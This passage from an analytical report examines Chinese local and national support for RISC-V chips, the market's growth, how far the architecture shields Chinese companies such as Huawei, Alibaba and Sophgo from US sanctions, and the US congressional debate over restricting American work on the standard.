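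The commission also proposes several subsidies. The city would pay 30 per cent of a company's research costs, up to 50 million yuan per project. Local carmakers buying Chongqing's RISC-V chips for the first time would get back 10 per cent of the price, up to 10 million yuan a year. Unlike the research grants, this second subsidy addresses the risk a carmaker takes when it replaces a proven chip with a new one. The subsidies and the 10-billion-yuan fund, which RISC-V would have to share with display technology, are only recommendations in a study.

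Beijing's development zone offers companies places to try out their chips. Its plan opens ten application areas to RISC-V and gives selected companies ten months of concentrated support. Chengdu's fund invests in projects by StarFive, the processor-core designer Nuclei and others. Zhejiang funds a centre, run by Zhejiang Lab and Zhejiang University, that is developing energy-efficient processors for large AI models.

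Hefei's 5 billion yuan is the largest sum in the table apart from Chongqing's proposal, but it is a poor measure of support for RISC-V. A chip factory can make processors with any instruction set, so the investment would help a company that designs Arm chips just as much.

Shenzhen and Shanghai also support RISC-V, though the total amount of their support is unclear. Shenzhen gives priority to RISC-V hardware and software among its general-purpose chip projects, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划*. Shanghai has set aside 50,000 square metres for RISC-V companies in its Zhangjiang chip district, and nine companies had moved in by the time of the Chongqing study.

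The study's figures need some care. It places StarFive in Shenzhen in the main text and in Shanghai in an appendix. It also states that T-Head shipped 52.5 million RISC-V processors in 2023, a share of about 35 per cent. This implies a total of only 150 million, but MIIT credits China with more than half of the several billion RISC-V chips shipped worldwide in 2024. The commission may have counted only some types of processor, but it doesn't explain which. The amounts for Chengdu and Zhejiang come from the same study and may still be right, but an announcement from either government would be better evidence.

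### How much of the growth is due to policy

Sales of RISC-V "main control chips" in China rose from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) in 2025, according to an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan in China Daily's *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026). The newspaper does not define the term, but it probably means chips whose RISC-V cores run the whole device, such as a microcontroller in a washing machine. This would exclude the many chips in which a small RISC-V core does a supporting job, such as managing power inside a graphics processor. The estimate covers chip sales, so it is also a poor guide to how much companies like Alibaba earn from licensing cores.

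The Chongqing commission gives a similar figure for the world market, 56.5 billion yuan in 2024, and expects it to reach 440.4 billion in 2030. Its forecast growth of 38.7 per cent a year from 2025 implies a market of about 86 billion yuan in 2025. If both estimates use the same definition, China accounted for roughly 44 per cent of world sales that year.

China's share of the number of chips may be higher. Shi said that China accounted for more than half of RISC-V shipments in 2024, according to GMT8 Press' *Accelerate Transformation to Drive Scale Applications of RISC-V Chips*. The two shares would be consistent if Chinese RISC-V chips are cheaper than average, which is likely because many are simple embedded chips. Total worldwide shipments in 2024 are uncertain, though. Shi put them at several billion, and the Chongqing commission puts them at over 10 billion.

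General growth in the chip industry accounts for little of the increase. Zhou Meng of the CESA committee puts annual growth in Chinese chip design at nearly 30 per cent. At that rate, sales would have roughly tripled in four years, but RISC-V sales grew 34-fold, from a very small base.

National policy can't explain much of it either, because the policy came too late. The estimate ends in 2025, the year Reuters reported the draft guidance and MIIT's officials began giving their speeches. Local governments and state institutes had supported RISC-V for longer, helping to train engineers and produce designs that companies could use. But XiangShan, the best-known result, reached commercial server chips only recently, so it can't have added much to sales before 2026.

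Low cost better explains most of the growth. The saving on licence fees adds up over millions of cheap chips, and designers can leave out instructions that a product doesn't need. The same reasons attract companies that Chinese policy does not affect. Qualcomm, a major Arm customer, bought the RISC-V designer Ventana and is developing a RISC-V chip for wearable devices with Google. TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* (2026) attributes these moves to Arm's fees and limits on customisation.

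Cost also matters to some buyers of AI systems. At an event that Che and Goh covered, Sun Haitao, a manager at a China Mobile subsidiary, gave the example of a RISC-V system that costs 10 million yuan and reaches only about 30 per cent of the level of Nvidia or Huawei. He said three such systems might still be cheaper overall.

Huxiu (虎嗅) lists policy as one of four causes, along with demand for AI, US export controls and lower costs. It argues that neither Europe nor the United States has an equivalent to China's combination of central direction and local money. That may be true, but the European Union also funds RISC-V. Its DARE project, which aims to move high-performance computing to RISC-V processors, has a budget of about 240 million euros.

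Policy could have a larger effect on servers than it has had on embedded chips. Server customers care more about reliable software than about a small saving per chip, and some of the largest, such as the telecoms operators, are state-owned. Bao told Science and Technology Daily that an operator was already using RISC-V servers in its 5G business. Frost & Sullivan expects the Chinese market to reach 219.4 billion yuan by 2030, which would require growth of about 42 per cent a year.

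## Whether RISC-V protects Chinese companies from sanctions

Demand alone would not produce growth on that scale, because Chinese chip companies still rely on technology that the United States can cut off. RISC-V removes the risk of losing an instruction set licence, but a processor also needs a core, design software, a factory and programs, and RISC-V helps much less with those.

### The "impossible triangle"

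Wayne Dai of VeriSilicon set out the Chinese industry's argument at a conference in 2025, and others now call it the "impossible triangle". According to 虎嗅, Dai named three things that a country wants from a processor architecture: plenty of software and suppliers, control over its own chips, and independence from foreign owners. He argued that no established option offers all three:

- x86 has the most software, but Chinese companies cannot control it.
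- Arm sells licences, so Chinese companies can build and adapt Arm chips, but a foreign company still defines the architecture and may withhold it.
- A private Chinese instruction set, such as Loongson's LoongArch, is independent and controllable, but it has too few users to attract much software.

Dai believes RISC-V could offer all three, because no single company can withhold it, any designer can adapt it, and enough companies worldwide use it to support a large body of software. He does not claim that RISC-V already offers them, and he is not a neutral source, since he chairs a RISC-V trade association.

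虎嗅 uses Vera, Nvidia's Arm-based server processor, to illustrate the worry about Arm. In June 2026 Nvidia was preparing to take orders from Chinese customers as early as August, at more than $20,000 per processor. One large Chinese cloud company was considering more than 300 two-processor servers, which it would first test in data centres abroad. Chinese buyers could still get Arm chips, but Nvidia controlled the price and supply.

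An instruction set alone gives a company little protection from sanctions. After the United States put Loongson on the Entity List in March 2023, the company kept LoongArch, its own instruction set, but its suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology.

| Layer | How a Chinese company could lose access | What RISC-V changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The owner refuses a licence | Removes the risk |
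| Core | The designer refuses to supply it | Allows Chinese companies to design, share or sell their own |
| Design software | The United States restricts sales | Very little |
| Manufacturing | A factory refuses orders, or cannot buy equipment | Nothing |
| Programs | The owner never adapts them | Adds work, but shares it with foreign companies |

### Huawei and Alibaba

Huawei's experience is the best test of the danger of relying on Arm. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Arm told its staff about the consequences the same day, according to the BBC's *Huawei*. In an internal memo, it instructed them to halt "all active contracts, support entitlements, and any pending engagements" with Huawei, as Tomás reported in *Arm suspends business with Huawei due to US export ban*. Arm is a British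 company, but it believed the ban applied because its designs contained US-origin technology.

Most of the chips Huawei designed used Arm, including those in its phones, servers, cameras and routers, according to TechNode's *Arm restores ties with Huawei* (2019). Arm resumed business with Huawei that September, about four months after the memo. Arm's lawyers had decided that the v8 and v9 generations of its architecture were of UK origin and therefore outside the ban, according to The Verge Today's *ARM will continue to license chip architecture to Huawei after all* (2019).

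The episode supports Dai's argument, since Huawei's supply depended on how a foreign company's lawyers read US law. RISC-V has no owner who could send such a memo. However, Huawei regained access to Arm's technology and still uses it for its most demanding processors. In 2025 it launched laptops with its own Arm-based Kirin X90, and it plans a 256-core Arm server processor for 2028, according to TeckNexus, a technology news site.

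Huawei uses RISC-V mostly in smaller chips. In 2024 it shipped over 50 million RISC-V Lingxiao chips for smart home products, according to the Chongqing commission. In July 2025 one of its chip subsidiaries launched a range that included RISC-V microcontrollers, as Li reported in *Huawei's 'Little HiSilicon' launches all-out chip blitz*. If RISC-V decisively protected Chinese companies from sanctions, Huawei would have had more reason than almost any other company to move its servers to it. Huawei has probably kept its servers on Arm because its Arm processors already have software and customers.

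A later restriction did Huawei more lasting damage. In 2020 the United States blocked foreign sales of chips to the company, according to Taiwan News. This cut Huawei off from factories abroad, which it would also have needed to make RISC-V chips.

In 2022, Arm reportedly could not sell its fastest server cores, the Neoverse V family, to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. The restriction applied to finished designs, so Alibaba needed a replacement core more than a new instruction set. RISC-V let it design one, the C950, without anyone's permission. Smaller companies can start from XiangShan, a free RISC-V core.

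Some RISC-V cores don't offer this protection. StarFive's best-known chip contains cores from an American company, and the US government could order that company to stop supplying them. The Chongqing commission writes that the city's chip industry still depends on outside licences for high-performance cores.

### Design software and factories

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a core into a pattern that a factory can print, and to check that pattern for errors. Experts told Che in 2022 that RISC-V would not shield Chinese companies from all sanctions, because American companies dominate the EDA market. Che also noted a Bloomberg report that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Synopsys, an American supplier, had provided such software to Huawei's chip design company. The United States began requiring licences for EDA sales to China in May 2025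 but withdrew the requirement in July. XiangShan's free testing tools help engineers find mistakes in a core's logic, but they do not replace the software that lays out a chip.

Manufacturing is a larger problem, as Sophgo's case shows. Sophgo, a Beijing company that makes RISC-V chips, used the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In October 2024 TSMC found a chip that Sophgo had ordered in a Huawei AI processor and suspended shipments to Sophgo. The processor was Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). Taiwan News reported that Sophgo denies doing business with Huawei.

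BIS put Sophgo and 15 other entities on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. *Additions to the Entity List* (BIS, 2025) gives reasons including work on advanced chips that help China develop weapons and surveillance systems, sales to Chinese public security agencies, and a risk that products would reach Huawei. Suppliers need a licence to provide these companies with anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse it. For them, the rules also cover certain goods that factories outside the United States make with American technology.

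RISC-V is not among the reasons for Sophgo's listing, and a company that designed Arm chips would have lost access to TSMC in the same way. Sophgo could use the instruction set without permission, but it still needed a factory to make its chips.

The day before, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) had announced stricter checks for manufacturers of advanced chips. In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that a loophole in the rule on these checks was still open and might be letting high-end chips reach China. Chinese companies may therefore still get some chips from abroad, but they can't plan a server business around that supply.

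It is therefore unclear who will make the C950. Alibaba has verified it at 5 nanometres but still needs a factory for large-scale production. TSMC can make 5-nanometre chips but must follow US rules. A Chinese factory would be politically safer, but 虎嗅 lists China's immature advanced manufacturing among RISC-V's unsolved problems. It also expects data centres to adopt the architecture more slowly than most people think. SpacemiT's V100 is much easier to manufacture because it uses an older 12-nanometre process.

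The C950's matrix unit could also bring it closer to the US limits than an ordinary processor. According to Jacob Feldgoise's January 2024 analysis for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the controls then covered only the most advanced specialised AI chips for data centres. BIS does not intend to loosen its performance threshold, so general-purpose processors should eventually exceed it as they improve.

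### The software gap

Software has to be adapted to run on RISC-V, so a user can lack a program even if nobody withholds it. The clearest measure of this gap is the Chongqing commission's 2025 openEuler count, in which RISC-V has about a tenth as many packages as x86 and Arm. The count is a rough measure because a server that runs a single database needs only a small part of those packages, while one missing program can make RISC-V unusable for a bank. The RISC-V total has probably grown since 2025.

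The commission also says that chip makers are slow to get their drivers, the programs that let an operating system use a particular chip, into the main version of Linux. The teams behind each operating system then have to maintain their own modified versions of Linux. According to the commission, Chinese core designers also support RISC-V's debugging standards poorly, which makes faults harder to trace.

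Custom instructions add to the problem by tying programs to one company's chips. According to Huxiu (虎嗅), one Chinese company has delivered a 40-core server processor that has no custom instructions and is fully compatible with RVA23. Alibaba, by contrast, has taken the risk of using its own matrix instructions.

A report on a China Computer Federation conference, *From Technology to Industry, The Future of the RISC-V Ecosystem*, recommends against competing directly with x86 and Arm for now and favours newer fields such as AI and edge computing (processing data near its source). That seems sensible, since these fields have less existing software to adapt. But this strategy would do little to help a company that has lost access to ordinary server processors.

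RISC-V has an advantage over LoongArch because Google, Qualcomm and other foreign companies have their own reasons to improve RISC-V software, and much of that work is public. Loongson and its partners have to do far more of the work on LoongArch software themselves.

### What US export rules leave out

US law currently protects this cooperation in two ways. The first is an exemption for published information in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. The exemption doesn't cover some encryption software or files that machines can use to make guns. The RISC-V manual and XiangShan's source code appear to qualify as published, but an American company's secret core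 design does not, nor does private engineering advice to a Chinese customer.

The second exemption covers work on unfinished standards. BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* lets participants share technology without a licence if the standard is public or they intend to publish it. The technology must also be either absent from BIS's main control list or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, although certain encryption technology also qualifies. An American engineer can therefore usually discuss a draft RISC-V specification with an engineer from Huawei, but cannot use the meeting to hand over the details of an advanced chip.

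BIS created this exemption after its decision to add Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 disrupted American participation in standards for 5G mobile networks, according to its *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*. In 2020 BIS allowed companies to release some technology to Huawei in standards bodies, but American companies still held back because other members of those bodies were also on the Entity List. BIS extended the permission to many of those members in 2022, and in July 2024 it removed qualifying standards work from the scope of the regulations. It concluded that losing American leadership in standards was a far greater threat to national security than the limited release of low-level technology.

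BIS wrote the exemptions and can change them, and US law allows it to issue export rules without first asking for public comment. A new rule could stop Americans from contributing to RISC-V, but Chinese companies would keep the documents they already have.

### The debate in Washington

In October 2023, members of Congress began pressing the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said that China was developing open chip architecture "to dodge our sanctions and grow its chip industry", quoted in Tech Wire Asia's *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (2023).

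In a letter of 1 November 2023, lawmakers from both parties made the fullest case for restrictions (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They argued that Chinese membership of the RISC-V association had risen sharply since 2018, as the United States tightened its controls, and that American engineers did much of the association's work. They said Chinese companies could therefore gain expertise through RISC-V that they would need a licence to obtain for other architectures. They gave the example of Biren, an AI chip company on the Entity List that was reportedly working with RISC-V. They also noted that Huawei's chip company and the National University of Defense Technology, both on the list, had joined CESA's new RISC-V committee.

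The lawmakers wanted Americans to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. The government could then see what American companies were sharing and stop some of the exchanges. The lawmakers also wanted the United States and its allies to develop RISC-V together without China.

The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them. It added that it had to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024).

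Opponents of restrictions argue that they would come too late and would mainly hurt Americans. Calista Redmond of RISC-V International said that no single company or country controlled the standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*. She also warned that restrictions would slow the development of better chips worldwide, TechCentral reported. An American electronics designer with a small business described his reliance on RISC-V in an open letter, bunnie studios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*. His products use RISC-V processors, and he uses the community's free tools and designs and contributes improvements of his own.

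Feldgoise reached a similar conclusion for CSET, although he accepted that RISC-V might weaken future US controls on general-purpose processors. He wrote that BIS cannot stop RISC-V International from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members, because the organization is in Switzerland, and that its only clear option is to restrict Americans. Start-ups might then move abroad and larger companies might return to proprietary instruction sets, while Chinese members carried on without them. He proposed that the government support American use of RISC-V instead.

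The opponents of a licence requirement have the better evidence. Restrictions on standards work have already backfired in 5G, and BIS itself has documented the damage. The lawmakers are right that Chinese companies benefit from American work on RISC-V, but they did not show that a licence requirement would remove much of that benefit.

Senator Mark Warner proposed a narrower measure in a September 2025 letter to BIS (Senator Warner's office, 2025). He acknowledged that the export rules have not historically applied to most open-source technology, but asked BIS to consider using its "deemed export" powers where companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei and Phytium, help to govern a project. A deemed export occurs when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. BIS would probably have to narrow its exemptions first, because published information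 and most standards work are not controlled technology.

Warner also wrote that Chinese companies made up nearly half of the association's board. That is closer to their share of premier members in 2025 than to their share of directors, which was 6 of 22 in November 2026.

No US rule or bill aimed at RISC-V appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The exemption for published information was still in force in August 2026, and BIS had last amended it in April 2024. Congress has concentrated on chips and the machines that make them. In April 2026, two senators and a representative introduced a bill to tighten controls on advanced chipmaking equipment and get the Netherlands and Japan to match them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). By July the Senate was considering three measures, on AI chip sales, chipmaking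 equipment and smuggling, according to an article on Senator Banks's website (2026). In November lawmakers were still calling for new limits on chip exports, as Mollenkamp reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026).

The equipment bill could hurt Chinese RISC-V companies more than a restriction on the standard would. Without better machines, Chinese factories would struggle to make chips like the C950, and the companies that design these chips would still depend on factories abroad.

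Qi Xiaoning, a vice-president of Alibaba, said on 7 July 2026 that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were working on RISC-V "as one unified ecosystem", according to Shen (2026), in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*. He was speaking at a conference held by the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, and Alibaba would lose a great deal from a split over RISC-V. But Chinese and American companies still sit on the same committees in the association, which supports his basic point.

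Dai's argument depends on that cooperation. If Washington forced American companies out, Chinese designers could keep using every specification published so far and write their own extensions. But they would have to do more of the software work alone, a problem Loongson already has.
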